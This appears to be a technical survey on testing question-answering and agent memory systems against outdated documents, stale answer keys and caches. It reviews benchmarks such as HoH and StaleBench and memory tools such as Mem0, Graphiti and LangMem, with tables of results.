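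GPT-5's accuracy without documents fell to between 1% and 14%. Liu and colleagues state in their abstract that the method reduces leakage by at least 78%, but their results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show reductions of 71% and 67% on two of the three sets. Each set had 70 to 100 questions. The method still did much better than asking a model to write new questions from scratch. Writing from scratch produced a question about the well-known film *Pan's Labyrinth*, and another that gave an invented guitarist to the Echoes, a name the model associated with a real band.

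The new questions may also be harder than the old ones. With the correct documents, GPT-5 scored 84% on the original version of one set and 43% on the SeedRG version. This drop is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' argument that keeping the structure of the reasoning preserves the difficulty. GPT-5 probably answered some of the original questions from memory, but swapping names may also have left documents that no longer support the answer, so people should check a sample of the new questions and their documents.

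A model may be able to answer questions about invented facts without the documents. For *NeoQA*, GPT-4o wrote 15 series of ten fictional news events, and articles about them. Glockner and colleagues compared the names with Wikipedia and chose each next event at random from several incompatible options, to avoid retelling real events under new names. But GPT-4 Turbo, without the articles, still answered 53.6% of the questions that combine two facts, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers found no obvious clues and suspect that the right options looked more likely to a model related to the one that wrote them. It would be safer to have an unrelated model write the items, and still run the closed-book control.

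Testers can also use real changes from after the model's training, but the official cutoff is only a rough guide. When Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo news quizzes without documents, its accuracy dropped sharply around March 2023, although its reported cutoff was December 2023. *Test of Time* (2026) reports that having a language model rewrite the questions can remove such a drop, so the absence of a drop does not show that the model had already seen the later facts.

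Removing every question the model can answer without its store can make a test understate the harm a stale store does. If the model gets only 2% of the changed cases right without the store, a stale store can't lower that by more than 2 points. If the store also adds 60 points on unchanged cases, the break-even share (the share of changed cases at which the losses cancel the gains) would be at least 60/62, or about 97%, and the operator would conclude that almost any stale store is worth keeping. Invented facts are good for testing whether a system follows an outdated entry. To find the break-even share, the tester should use questions with a realistic mix of known and unknown answers, and count a confident wrong answer as worse than "I don't know".

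### Answer keys that go out of date

An answer key can also go out of date, which is particularly damaging in a test of staleness because the key then rewards the stale answer and penalizes the current one. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem in five popular sets of factual questions, using eight language models.

They first had a language model pick out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a factual answer that can change. In July 2025 they searched Wikipedia and the wider web for the current answers. They then compared three answers to each question: the key k, the current answer c and the model's answer m. Their measures are shares of the time-sensitive questions:

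- Dataset Drift Score: the share with k ≠ c, so the key is outdated.
- Evaluation Misleading Rate: the share with m = c but m ≠ k, so the model is right and loses the mark.
- Temporal Alignment Gap: the share with m = c minus the share with m = k. It is positive if the model agrees more often with the current answers than with the key.

The last two columns below are for GPT-4o-mini.

| Question set | Time-sensitive questions | Reported drift | Misleading rate | Alignment gap, in points |
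|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 19.9% | +7.6 |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 17.1% | +4.4 |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 24.1% | +13.0 |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 23.1% | +15.6 |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 22.1% | +14.9 |

Across all models and question sets, the misleading rate ranged from 7.6% to 24.1%, and 70% of the alignment gaps were positive. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. Including it moved GPT-4o-mini's gap from +4.4 to −14.9 points, which suggests that outdated passages made the model's answers more likely to match the old key.

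If the paper's other results are right, its drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions must be wrong. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer on 77.8% of questions, including 17.1% where it didn't match the key. It therefore matched both on the remaining 60.7%. The key must have been current for those questions, so drift can't be much above 39%. The same reasoning puts drift on Natural Questions at 35% or more. Both doubtful scores also appear in the paper as another model's accuracy against current answers, so they may be copying errors. The other three drift scores agree with the rest of the results to within about a percentage point.

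The effect on a whole question set is smaller. A reviewer multiplied the drift score by the share of time-sensitive questions and got 0.8% for TriviaQA and 7.2% for TruthfulQA. Jiang and colleagues replied that their measures cover only the time-sensitive questions. The reviewer's adjustment is reasonable for a general test of knowledge, but in a test of staleness nearly every changed item is time-sensitive, so the unadjusted drift scores are the relevant ones.

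People who checked 105 of the new answers judged about 90% to be accurate, so some of the apparent drift probably comes from bad searches. A wrong key is also not always an outdated one. In their reply to the reviewer, Jiang and colleagues cite a BoolQ question on whether viewers have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The answer in the key is yes, but viewers can now watch free with adverts. The passage describes a paid version without adverts, which suggests that a free version already existed when someone wrote the key. A tester should therefore confirm that the old answer was once true before calling it outdated.

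Updating an answer key costs little compared with the rest of a test. Searching for current answers to 798 questions cost $49.53, or about six cents each. Checking the answers by hand takes longer, but a hundred-item test needs only a few hours of checking.

### A checklist with one example filled in

The example is a test of an assistant that answers visitors' questions about a company. The tester invents the company and writes its January web pages, which contain 200 facts. By June, 40 of those facts have changed. The test has 100 questions, and the smallest groups of questions have ten each, which is enough to show only very one-sided differences.

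| Choice | Entry for the company assistant |
|---|---|
| Source of the change | Invented edits, with a smaller set of dated changes from a real company's website for comparison |
| Amount and location | 40 of 200 facts, half of them about one office that moved and half spread over other pages |
| Changed facts | 40 questions: notices state 30 of the changes, and staff messages only imply the other 10 |
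| When the evidence arrives | Half in an earlier conversation, half with the question |
| Unchanged facts | 40 questions, half of them about pages on which something else changed |
| Returning values | 10 questions about facts that changed in March and changed back by June |
| Misleading evidence | 10 questions in which someone forwards last year's price list, with its date visible, although the January prices still apply |
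| Closed-book control | Every question three times without pages, notices or messages, recording old and new values separately |
| Answer key | The value of each fact in January, March and June; for the real company, a fresh check on the day of the test |
| Simple rules to run first | Always use the page; use only the latest message; use the latest message if there is one, otherwise the page |
| Human check | Two people answer every question from the documents, and the tester repairs or drops items on which they disagree |

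## Testing question answering over outdated documents

Early benchmarks on changing facts mainly tested whether a system's answers were up to date. The 2,340 questions in RealTime QA and the 600 in FreshQA are about the latest information, such as who holds an office now. According to Ouyang and colleagues, neither set includes the previous answer or the text that supported it. When a system gets a question wrong, the tester therefore can't easily tell whether it used an outdated page, found the wrong page or made something up.

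Each question in HoH, a benchmark by Ouyang and colleagues, comes with the current answer, the outdated answer and a sentence of evidence for each. A tester can give a model both sentences and see which one it follows.

### How HoH finds facts that changed

The facts come from monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. A diff program, which programmers use to compare versions of code, found 3.7 million pairs of sentences that differed from one copy to the next. Most of these edits changed only the wording. Simple rules removed spelling corrections, swapped pronouns, common rephrasings such as "United States" for "USA", and edits that only added or only deleted text. About 943,000 pairs remained.

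A small language model then judged which of these edits changed a fact, and kept about 134,000. Ouyang and colleagues had trained it on about 1,600 human-labelled sentence pairs, and it was right on 96.8% of the labelled pairs they had held back. For each edit it kept, a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a question that the old and new sentences answer differently. For example, Wikipedia listed Lord de Mauley as Master of the Horse, a post in the British royal household, in June and Lord Ashton of Hyde in July. After automatic quality checks, 96,124 questions remained. Human reviewers checked 500 of them and found at least 98% acceptable on every criterion.

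Some of the questions are still rather odd. One asks which opponent the Jamaican football team had played when an editor last updated the table of its players' goals. The dates in HoH can also lag behind events. For this question, Jamaica played Venezuela on 30 June, but the copy of 1 July still gave an earlier opponent, and HoH dates the new answer to 1 August. A tester can use HoH to compare old and new evidence, but not to measure how quickly a system catches up with a real event. Because HoH leaves out pure additions and deletions, it also has few facts that simply stopped being true, such as who held an office that nobody fills any more.

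HoH also has its own search engine, which holds 219,463 articles, including current and earlier versions of the same article. It ranks articles by matching words and lowers the score of older versions. In the standard set-up, it returns 20 articles, the software cuts them into short passages, and an embedding model picks five passages for the language model that answers the question. A right answer earns one point, "Unsure" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses one point. Llama 3.1 70B scored 51.7 out of a possible 100, Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.0 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 29.9.

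### What one outdated passage costs

Those totals combine failures to find the right passage with failures to read it properly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also tested the readers alone, on passages the researchers chose. The fairest comparison in their results is between two prompts with three passages each. One has the current passage and two on the topic that don't contain the answer. The other has the current passage, the outdated one and one that doesn't contain the answer.

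| Reader | Right answers, without and with the outdated passage | "Unsure" | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% → 81.1% | 2.8% → 4.7% | 4.3% → 14.1% |
| GPT-4o | 92.8% → 78.4% | 2.8% → 6.5% | 4.4% → 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% → 66.9% | 5.6% → 14.4% | 4.9% → 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% → 54.5% | 18.8% → 25.7% | 4.1% → 19.9% |

GPT-4o answered 1,000 questions and the other models answered 10,000. Llama 70B lost 12 points of accuracy, mostly to wrong answers. Llama 8B lost 23 points, but 9 of those went to "Unsure" answers, which are less harmful. The paper's headline figure, a drop of at least 20%, seems to refer to the combined score. That score falls by two points whenever a right answer turns into a wrong one, so the drop overstates how many answers changed.

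The paper calls every wrong answer harmful, whether it gives the outdated value or some other one. Since the models were wrong only 4–5% of the time without the outdated passage, most of the additional errors made with it probably give the outdated value. A tester can count these exactly by comparing each wrong answer with the outdated value recorded in HoH.

The losses are much larger when the model gets the outdated passage but not the current one. Llama 70B then answered 81% of the questions wrongly, compared with 29% when it had no passages. For Qwen, which nearly always said "Unsure" without passages, the figures were 69% and 2%. The models had little chance of avoiding these errors, because they could see each passage's date but couldn't tell from a date a few months back that someone new held a post. A model could avoid the errors by saying "Unsure" about every page of that age, but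 it would not be much use.

These results also give a break-even share. When the share of questions with only an outdated passage is above it, a model does better without retrieval. Llama 70B scores 88.7 with the current passage, −19.2 with no passage and −67.1 with only the outdated one. The current passage therefore raises the score by 107.9 and the outdated one lowers it by 47.9, which puts the break-even share at 69%. For Qwen it is 56%. If a wrong answer loses five points instead of one, the shares drop to 44% and 17%. Qwen's share is lower because without the outdated passages it would have declined to answer and lost nothing. The shares for both models are probably too high for ordinary use, because every question in HoH concerns a recent change, and models can answer many everyday questions without retrieval.

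### Results on newer models

The models in HoH date from 2024. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones and criticized the benchmark. In HoH the outdated evidence is almost always older than the current evidence, so a program that picks the newest document would get nearly everything right. The 2024 models were given the date of every document and told to use the most up-to-date information, but they still did much worse than that program would.

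Hu and colleagues added other kinds of misleading documents so that the rule would not be enough. One example is about the record for most Album of the Year awards. An outdated page lists Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea as sharing the record with four. A newer page lists Taylor Swift as the record holder, but it counts only artists. The hardest versions also include outdated pages with a new date and pages with invented claims, first with their web addresses visible and then without. The table gives accuracy on 144 questions.

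| Reader | Only the evidence needed | Outdated pages added | Outdated and off-target pages | Redated and invented pages too | The same, web addresses hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.8% | 64.6% | 55.6% | 43.1% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 63.9% | 61.8% | 43.1% | 34.7% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 64.2% | 56.8% | 51.4% | 34.8% | 28.6% |

Outdated pages alone lowered these models' scores by 6 to 8 points, which is nine questions for GPT-5.4-mini. The losses in HoH were 12 to 23 points. The two tests use different questions and scoring, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress, but the 2024 losses probably overstate how much current models lose when they see both versions. The last two columns are less informative about staleness because they also test resistance to misinformation. Hu and colleagues left larger models out of this test because running one could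 cost almost $900.

The researchers also tested larger models on the same questions with live web search. With search, GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% of the full set and 42 of the 49 questions from FreshQA, compared with 34 of those 49 without search. To find out why a system failed, the researchers reran it with only the documents it needed. If it succeeded, they ran it again with those documents and everything else it had retrieved. A failure on this second rerun meant that the extra documents had distracted the system from the evidence. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, errors after retrieval were more common than failures to find the evidence, and distraction caused most of the errors after retrieval.

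An outdated document is still a serious problem when no current one accompanies it. Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 one outdated document for each of 83 medical questions it had answered correctly without any document, and it then got 74 wrong. It also got 12 of 46 such questions wrong in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues do not state explicitly whether the prompt told GPT-5.5 to follow the document, which could greatly affect the results. In their main medical experiment, that instruction roughly doubled the share of correct answers that became wrong, to 66% for Llama 8B and 75% for Qwen 7B. Operators often include such instructions to stop a model from inventing things, so a tester should use the operator's real prompt.

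### Dates and expiry dates

Showing the model a date is the easiest remedy. Ahmed and colleagues tested it with their 50 pieces of lapsed guidance, changing only the date of the question. A perfect model would give the old answer to every question dated before the guidance changed and to none dated after, a gap of 100 percentage points between the two rates.

| Model | Dates only | A sentence stating when the guidance lapsed | The same information in a small table |
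|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 points | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models fail to infer from dates whether guidance still applies. That is a little harsh, because a page from 2015 and a question from 2025 don't imply that anything changed in between, and a model that has no information about the change can't infer it. The result for the expiry date is more useful because it shows that large models can apply one almost perfectly. But nobody knows the expiry date when they write the page. Someone has to add it after the change, and that person could often delete the page instead. Expiry dates therefore make most sense where old text has to stay available, as in law.

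Models also rely on dates that are wrong. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of the outdated and correct pages, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Misleading labels can also reduce accuracy. When Ahmed and colleagues labeled the outdated document "most current", Qwen 7B's share of lost answers rose from 37% to 61%, although Llama 8B's changed little. A website that automatically prints today's date on every page could easily mislead models in the same way.

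### Preferring recent documents

An operator can also try to keep outdated pages away from the reader. The search engine in HoH does this by lowering the score of older articles. This reduced the share of questions with an outdated version among the first five results from 88% to 50%, but it also reduced the share with the current version from 87% to 70%. The adjustment favors recent articles even when they are on other subjects, and it can lower the score of a page that is still correct but hasn't changed for months.

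Stronger preferences for newer passages also reduce outdated results, but they lose more of the current ones in return. Ouyang and colleagues tested two published retrieval methods that take time into account. MRAG cut the share of questions with an outdated passage in the top five from 55% to 6%, but it also cut the share with a current passage from 73% to 32%. TempRALM fell between these, at 24% and 47%. MRAG might still be the better choice when a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, since a reader model with no relevant passage often answers "Unsure".

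Ahmed and colleagues instead reorder the four best matches. Each document d gets the score

s(d, q) = 0.5 cos(d, q) + 0.5 r(d) + 0.1 I(d),

where cos(d, q) is its similarity to the question q, r(d) runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest, and I(d) is 1 if the text has explicit wording about one thing replacing another. With correct dates, this reduced the errors due to outdated documents by 4.6 to 10.0 points in four tests on medicine and law. Even then the error rate was between 53% and 61%. Part of the reason may be the scale of r. In an index that runs from 1990 to 2025, a page from 2025 has an advantage of only 0.5 × 2/35 = 0.03 over a page from 2023, so a slightly better match in wording is enough to put the older page first.

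Without dates, the reordering changed little, and in one test errors rose by about a point. With wrong dates, it never selected the current document. With correct dates, an idealized version that favored the newest document removed every such error for GPT-4o and Claude. This worked because the newest document was always the right one in that experiment, which is the same shortcut that Hu and colleagues criticize in HoH.

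Accuracy also depends on the order of the passages in the prompt, and the best order differs between models. When the prompt contained only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 70B answered 90% of the questions correctly with the newer passage first and 75% with it last. Qwen 7B improved from 42% to 70% when the newer passage was moved from first to last, and GPT-4o also did better with it last. An operator who changes the model should therefore test the order again.

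### Asking the model to judge

The losses in the first table occurred even though the prompts in HoH told the models to give an up-to-date answer. Ouyang and colleagues didn't run the same test without that instruction, so its effect is unknown.

The models were also asked separately whether a given answer was the most current one that the documents supported. When Llama 70B judged both the current and the outdated answer correctly, it answered 93% of the questions correctly. When it judged only the outdated answer correctly, it answered 52% correctly and gave a wrong answer to 36%. Easy questions probably raise both the judgement and the answer scores, so this doesn't prove that better judgement would produce better answers.

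Recognizing a problem with a document may not change a model's answer either. Ahmed and colleagues asked Qwen 7B to label the 87 outdated medical recommendations, and it called 76 of them uncertain, 10 current and one superseded. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it got 36 of 49 questions wrong even though it had labelled the evidence uncertain. Llama 8B called all 87 superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current recommendations.

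A more elaborate method has a model check every document first and pass on only those that look relevant and reliable. In Hu and colleagues' test with redated and invented pages, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen3.8-27B's by a similar amount, but lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's from 34.8% to 19.8%. When the only misleading pages were outdated ones, the check changed scores by between −2 and +4 points, so an operator whose main problem is old pages might well decide to skip it.

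### Saved answers and precomputed states

All these remedies work only if the system checks its documents when a question arrives. Some systems skip that step to save time and money. An answer cache stores earlier questions and their answers, and returns the stored answer when someone repeats a question. A semantic cache also does this for similar questions, which it finds by comparing embeddings. A system can instead save precomputed model states, like those in Shepard's tests. These are lists of numbers that the model computes for each word when it processes a document.

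If someone corrects the address on a company's contact page from Mill Street to Harbour Road, a visitor who asks for the address may still get "Mill Street", because the software returns an answer saved before the change without running the retriever. Dating the documents, reordering them or improving the instructions can't help, since the reader model never sees the corrected page. With a semantic cache, the answer may depend on the wording of the question. "Where is your office?" might match a saved question and get the old address, while "How do I get to you from the station?" leads to a fresh search and the new one.

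Precomputed states can keep traces of old text after an edit, because in most language models the numbers for each word depend on all the words before it. If the page goes on to say that visitors can park behind the building, the numbers for that sentence depend partly on "Mill Street", and replacing only the numbers for the address doesn't change them. The safe repair is to recompute everything from the edit onwards. Shepard's thirteen updates that brought no measurable improvement are a good reason to test any shortcut.

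To test a cache, the tester edits a page, waits until the index has the new version, and asks each question once with the cache on and once with it cleared. If the first answer is stale and the second is current, the cache caused the stale answer. When the cache holds precomputed states, the model processes the full current text from scratch in the second run. Each question needs several wordings, some close to saved questions and some unlike any of them.

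Delays in the index and the cache also add up. If the index refreshes every night and the cache keeps answers for seven days, a visitor may get an answer that is eight days out of date, although each setting looks reasonable by itself. A better cache records which document versions each answer came from and deletes the answer when one of those documents changes. This still fails if the company announces the move in a separate notice and leaves the contact page unchanged, because the saved answer didn't come from the notice and isn't deleted when the notice is published. An expiry time limits how long the cache keeps the wrong answer, but it also makes the system recompute many answers that were still right.

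## Testing agent memory stage by stage

An agent's memory has one more stage that can fail than a document index does, because the software itself decides what to write down after each session and whether a new remark replaces an old one. With a document index, an operator decides which pages to include and when to replace them.

Suppose a user tells an assistant in January that her sister lives in Leeds, and in June that her sister has moved to Cardiff. In September she asks for a train to her sister's, and the assistant suggests one to Leeds. It may never have stored the June message, which is a failure in writing to memory. It may have stored both messages but retrieved only the older one, or it may have passed both to the language model, which then picked Leeds. These failures produce the same wrong suggestion but need very different repairs.

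To find the cause, the tester saves what each stage produces and works through these checks in order.

| Check | Where the failure lies if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the store contain "Cardiff" after the June session? | Writing |
| Is "Cardiff" among the items retrieved in September? | Retrieval |
| Does the model answer "Cardiff" when it gets only that item? | Reading, even without any conflict |
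| Does it still answer "Cardiff" when it gets everything that the retriever selected? | Reading, because the other items misled the model |

*MemConflict* (2026) automates part of this. For each question, it records whether the answer is right and the position of the first retrieved memory that supports the right answer. These two measures separate retrieval errors from reading errors, but they don't show whether an outdated version of the memory was also retrieved, which can matter more than the position of the current one.

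### Real facts and five measures

Murshed built StaleBench from TempLAMA, a collection that uses dates in Wikidata to list who held a post or which team an athlete played for in each year from 2010 to 2020. Of TempLAMA's 5,839 facts, 892 had exactly one value in each year but changed at least once over the period. Murshed used 424 of these to tune the methods and the other 468 to test them.

Software turns each value into a short sentence, attaches the year as a separate label, and feeds the 995 test sentences to the memory in date order. Like the earlier question about Peter Sagan's team, each question names the person or organization but not the value, so its wording can't favor either version. The right answer is the value for the final year according to Wikidata's dates, so it doesn't depend on any of the systems under test.

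Murshed scores the retrieved sentences with five measures, each a share of the questions:

- current@1: the first result gives the current value of the right fact.
- Stale: the first result gives an outdated value of the right fact.
- Miss: the first result is about a different fact.
- current@k: the current value is somewhere in the first k results.
- contamination@k: the first k results contain both the current value and an outdated one.

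The first three add up to 100%. Contamination is harder to interpret, because a list that contains only the outdated version scores zero, just like a list that contains only the current one. A system could improve its contamination score by deleting the current version, so a tester should always report current@k alongside contamination.

Ordinary similarity search put the current version first for 46.4% of the questions and a stale one first for 53.0%. A simple fix, putting the newer of the two most similar sentences first, raised current@1 to 92.5%, but contamination@5 stayed at 97.4% because the outdated sentence had only moved down the list. The fix worked for 96.7% of the facts with two versions but only 53.3% of the 45 facts with three or more, where the current version may not be among the two most similar sentences.

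### The same first result and very different answers

Murshed then gave the first five results to two language models, Qwen2.5 14B and GLM-4.6, and asked them the questions. The table shows how often they answered correctly, first without years and then with the year beside each sentence.

| Method | current@1 | contamination@5 | Qwen, no years | GLM, no years | Qwen, years shown | GLM, years shown |
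|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Similarity search, newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Name matching, all versions kept | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Name matching, old versions overwritten | 98.9% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

The last two rows are the most important comparison in the paper. Both methods work out which person or organization the question is about and put the latest sentence about that fact first, so they return the same first sentence for all 468 questions. But one method keeps the old versions, which fill some of the other four places, and the other overwrites them. Without years, overwriting raises Qwen's score by 65.6 points and GLM's by 29.5. A tester who looked only at current@1 would call the two methods equal, and one who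 looked only at current@5 would choose the worse one, because a store that never deletes anything always contains the current version.

Overwriting old versions also frees some of the five places for sentences about other facts, so the two prompts differ in more than one way. Murshed therefore also built prompts directly. With only the current sentence in the prompt, Qwen answered 99.1% of the questions correctly and GLM 98.7%. Adding one outdated sentence after the current one lowered these figures to 31.4% and 59.2%, while adding it before the current one instead lowered them to 85.0% and 63.7%.

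Qwen evidently tends to answer with whichever version of a fact comes last. This explains why its answers got worse in the second row, even though the current sentence was ranked first much more often. The prompt listed the best match first, so moving the current sentence up left the outdated one closer to the question. When the same five sentences appeared in reverse order, Qwen's score with this method rose from 32.9% to 70.3%. Reversing the order changed none of its answers when the store had overwritten old versions by exact name, since there was only one sentence about each fact.

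It is a little unfair to call these reading failures. If two sentences name different teams for the same cyclist, a model cannot determine which is later without dates. Showing the years closed the gap between the last two methods for Qwen and reduced it to 1.5 points for GLM. A developer whose memory system stores reliable dates should therefore put them in the prompt before trying anything more elaborate.

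The models that Ouyang and colleagues tested could also see dates, yet an outdated passage still lowered their scores by 12 to 23 points. StaleBench uses single sentences written from templates, so conflicts are probably much easier to notice there than in passages from Wikipedia. In real memories, the difficulty is likely to be between the two, so the benefit of showing dates needs testing on memories that the system itself writes.

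### Recognizing a new version of an old fact

A memory that overwrites old versions must first detect that a new sentence is about a fact it already holds, which is called same-fact detection. People usually give someone's full name once and then use a shorter form, so repeating the full name in every sentence makes detection look easy. Murshed therefore ran the test again with short names in later sentences, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, wherever the software could derive one. The question and the first sentence about each fact kept the full name.

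| How the system matches sentences to facts | current@1, full names | current@1, short names |
|---|---|---|
| Exact full name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similarity of the whole sentence | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| A language model decides | 84.6% | 45.9% |
| Similar spelling of the name | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| A list of known short names | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Similar spelling, also applied to the question | 98.9% | 83.1% |
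| A list of short names, also applied to the question | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| The true identity of every fact, supplied by the tester | 97.9% | 82.7% |

Exact matching does so badly because the software can't find "Marcelo Ebrard" in a sentence about "Ebrard", so it stores the sentence as a new fact and leaves the old one in place. The question then uses the full name, so it is more similar to the oldest sentence than to any later one. The first result was stale for 80.8% of the questions, much worse than choosing at random between two versions.

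The spelling method cuts names into overlapping groups of three characters, then divides the number of groups two names share by the total number of different groups in the two names. On a simple count, "Ebrard" has four groups and "Marcelo Ebrard" has twelve, including those with the space. They share four, so the similarity is 4/12, or 0.33, which may be enough if no other name on the list comes closer. The motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi's name and his nickname "VR46" share no groups, so only a list of nicknames can connect them.

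Even perfect matching in the writing stage reached only 82.7%. The store then held only the latest version of each fact, but that version might say "Ebrard", and similarity search sometimes failed to find it when the question said "Marcelo Ebrard". Applying the spelling method to the question as well as the stored sentences reduced misses from 16.7% to 4.7%. This change fixes retrieval, although the problem looks like one in the writing stage, and a tester who measured only the final answer would be unlikely to discover it.

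These methods all used a list of names that contained exactly the subjects of the 468 test facts, which an ordinary system may not have. When Murshed expanded the list to 2,995 names, the spelling method went from 11.3 to 28.6 points behind perfect matching, and the version that also reads the question went from slightly ahead to 19.7 points behind. The language model had no list, so its low score doesn't show that models are bad at this task. It mostly failed by treating a new version of a fact as a separate fact, even though the right stored sentence was nearly always among the four candidates it was given.

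Wrong matches can do more damage than missed ones. With full names, the method that compares whole sentences overwrote an unrelated fact 73 times, and 26 facts disappeared from the store. Marking an old version as invalid instead of deleting it makes such mistakes reversible. With a good matching method, this gave the same accuracy as overwriting but made the store about twice as large.

### Late reports and wrong dates

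In StaleBench, each fact arrives when it becomes true, so the last sentence to arrive is always the current one. Real messages can arrive out of order, as when a colleague forwards an old email or an import loads last year's records after this year's.

When Murshed shuffled the order in which sentences arrived but kept the right dates, the method that overwrites by exact full name fell from 97.2% to 47.2%, while reranking by date was unaffected. Shuffling the dates instead lowered reranking from 92.5% to 48.4% and did not affect overwriting. A method that overwrites only when the new sentence has a later date still works when sentences arrive late, but fails when the dates are wrong. When both the order and the dates were wrong, every method scored between 44% and 48%, about the same as plain similarity search.

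In a milder, more realistic version of the test, an old report arrived late for one fact in ten, and overwriting scored 87.5%. Contamination stayed at zero because the store held only one sentence for each of those facts, the outdated one. This is also the worst case for the reader, since both models gave almost no right answers from an outdated sentence alone, with or without its year. The choice between keeping and overwriting old versions therefore depends on whether the operator trusts the dates or the order of arrival. A test should include some late reports even if they are rare in practice.

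### Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem

Murshed took 150 of the facts, which produced 329 sentences, and ran them through three memory systems that developers already use. All three use a language model to decide what to write. Mem0 compares each new statement with similar memories, and in one of the two releases tested it can add, update or delete a memory. Graphiti, the engine behind the memory service Zep, stores facts as links in a graph and marks a link invalid when a later statement contradicts it. LangMem, from the software company LangChain, adds new memories and rewrites similar old ones. Murshed also rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which, for each new fact, a model keeps, rewrites or deletes each of the five nearest stored facts.

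The table gives results without dates. Qwen2.5 14B read the retrieved memories and answered the questions in every case. It also made the writing decisions, except in rows that name GLM-4.6.

| System | Current value first | contamination@5 | Right answers | Right answers, short names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search, nothing overwritten | 46.0% | 97.3% | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Mem0, release 2.0.11 | 48.0% | 94.7% | 62.7% | 58.0% |
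| Mem0, release 0.1.118 | 57.3% | 59.3% | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Graphiti, default search | 34.7% | 94.7% | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, valid links first | 83.3% | 12.0% | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| LangMem | 77.3% | 17.3% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| LangMem, GLM-4.6 writing | 14.7% | 75.3% | 61.3% | 41.3% |
| ERASE | 86.0% | 10.0% | 86.7% | 80.7% |
| ERASE, GLM-4.6 writing | 95.3% | 6.0% | 98.0% | 81.3% |

Graphiti's problem is in retrieval. The data contained 179 replacements, and the writing stage marked 157 links as invalid, so it caught most of the changes. But the default search returns invalid links alongside valid ones and often ranks them higher. Moving the valid links to the top raised the share of correct answers by 30 percentage points without changing the store.

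Mem0's newer release has a problem at the writing stage because its ordinary function for storing statements can only add memories. It turned the 329 sentences into 857 memories without any updates, whereas the older release made 149 updates and 31 deletions. To test how well these changes replaced outdated values, Murshed gave the reader only the oldest retrieved memory about each subject. If the writing stage never replaces anything, that memory is outdated and nearly every answer is wrong. The reader got 0.7% right with the newer release, the same as with plain similarity search, and 35.3% with the older one. The older release therefore appears to have replaced the outdated value properly for only about a third of the facts.

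Keeping only the newest memory instead took the newer release to 99.3%. The current value had already been stored and retrieved, but the old versions misled the reader. The 99.3% is an upper limit because the newest memory is always right in this data. Both checks are easy to run on any system that lets testers see the retrieved memories.

LangMem's result depends heavily on which model writes the memories. GLM-4.6 merged separate statements into career histories, with a rider's teams and years in one long entry. These entries usually included both current and old values, and the reader model did worse with them than with Qwen's simpler memories. A quarter of the top entries also mentioned years after 2020, which none of the input sentences did, so GLM-4.6 must have added them from its training data. Some answers counted as wrong may have been true at a later date.

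ERASE shows the opposite risk. With Qwen making the decisions, it deleted facts about people whom the new sentence didn't mention, and the retrieved memories no longer contained any version of 13.3% of the facts. With GLM-4.6, the figure was 1.3%.

Identifying retrieved memories by their labels can also distort these scores, so a tester should score the text of the memories instead. For Mem0's older release, Murshed first used the label that links each memory to the statement that last updated it. By that measure, the current version came first for 91.3% of the questions, but the text of the memories contained the current value for only 57.3%, because many updates had changed the label and left the old sentence in place.

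A low score can also come from a mismatch between the memory system's instructions and the test. Mem0's standard instructions ask for facts about the user, but the sentences in StaleBench are about public figures. GLM-4.6 followed the instructions literally and stored nothing from 307 of the 329 sentences. With instructions that allowed facts about anyone, the reader answered 80.7% of the questions correctly. The test used only 150 facts and one reader, so differences of a few points between systems mean little. A report on such a test should give the release, the model and the instructions, since changing any of them could reverse the ranking.

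### Replacing one unrelated statement

The experiment by Poikarayil and colleagues focuses on the reading stage. It uses FactConsolidation, a task with questions about the list of numbered statements described earlier, in which a higher number means a newer fact. The task is part of MemoryAgentBench, a broader test of agent memory that Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026) introduced in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*.

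Poikarayil and colleagues first varied how much text a retriever, which ranked statements by matching words, could pass to Qwen2.5-7B. With a limit of 64 tokens, or about four statements, the model answered 45 of 100 questions correctly. With 512 tokens, or about 34 statements, it answered 32. The retrieved text always included the newest statement, so a test of retrieval alone would have given a perfect score at both limits. Even at 64 tokens, it also included the old version for all 74 questions that had one. The conflict was therefore already present at the lower limit, and the extra text apparently made it harder to resolve. On a longer list of 2,310 facts, the score fell from 69 to 58.

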